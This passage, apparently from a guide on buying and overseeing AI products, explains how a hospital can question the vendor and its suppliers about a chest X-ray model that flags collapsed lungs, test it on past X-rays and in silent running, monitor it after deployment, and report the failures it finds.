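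A published summary of feedback may be the cheapest improvement. If the app company told every clinic that several customers had reported missing medicines, the other clinics would know what to look for. The company might worry that lawyers would use the summary against it. A neutral organisation that collects the reports and removes the clinics' names would reduce that risk for the clinics, but less for the company.

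### A hospital buys a diagnostic model

Suppose an American hospital wants a program that flags collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The vendor fine-tuned a base model on images from three other hospitals, and a contractor labelled the images. The hospital has a contract only with the vendor, so the vendor has to pass the hospital's questions to its own suppliers.

| Who should know | What to ask | Why it matters |
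|---|---|---|
| The three hospitals | Which patients and X-ray machines are in the data? | The buyer's patients and machines may be different |
| The labelling contractor | Did labellers look at the images or only at doctors' reports, and how did they settle disagreements? | A report may describe a collapse that doctors have already treated |
| The maker of the base model | Which version is this, and did its training data include any of the test images? | Test results are too good if the model has seen the images before |
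| The vendor | How many collapsed lungs does the program find in patients without a chest drain? | Patients without a drain are the ones who most need an alarm |

A chest drain is a tube doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. In 2020 Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that an image model did much worse on patients without a drain, because most of the collapsed lungs in its data came from patients who had one. The sepsis model had a similar problem when it relied on signs that doctors had already begun treatment.

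The hospital should ask for numbers and the vendor's list of known failures. If the vendor doesn't know an answer, the hospital has at least learned what it needs to test itself. The contract should let the hospital publish its results, guarantee notice of updates, and require the vendor to respond to fault reports by a deadline.

Before anyone relies on the program, the hospital should run it on past X-rays and compare its answers with those of radiologists who haven't seen the program's answers. Then it should run the program silently for several weeks, so that staff can count the alarms without acting on them. If 2% of the past X-rays show a collapsed lung, the hospital needs about 5,000 images to get 100 cases. If the program finds 90 of those, its true detection rate is probably between 83% and 94%. A group that makes up a tenth of the patients would have only 10 cases, and finding 9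 would be consistent with a true rate from about 60% to 98%. A hospital that wants reliable figures for smaller groups will have to combine its results with those of other hospitals.

Testing has to continue after the program goes into use. Leest and colleagues divide this monitoring into verification, which checks whether incoming data still resembles what the model's developers assumed, and validation, which checks whether the model still does its job. A new X-ray machine could trigger a verification alert without doing any harm, so staff should keep a dated record of new machines, software updates and changes in the mix of patients.

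Validation is harder because the program gives no alert when it misses a case. If it misses 10% of collapsed lungs and wrongly flags 10% of other images, checking a random 100 of the X-rays it clears each month would find fewer than three missed cases a year. It would be more efficient to look up every patient later treated for a collapsed lung and check whether the program flagged their earlier X-rays.

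When staff find a failure, they should first tell a named person in the hospital with the authority to switch the program off. The vendor needs the version number, the error rate, the number of X-rays used to calculate it and an example without identifying details. If the fault may have started in the base model, the vendor should pass this information on to that model's maker. Reports to the Food and Drug Administration are required for some serious failures and useful for others. A patient safety organisation can warn other hospitals. The hospital should also recheck the X-rays of patients the program may have wrongly cleared and call back anyone who still needs treatment.
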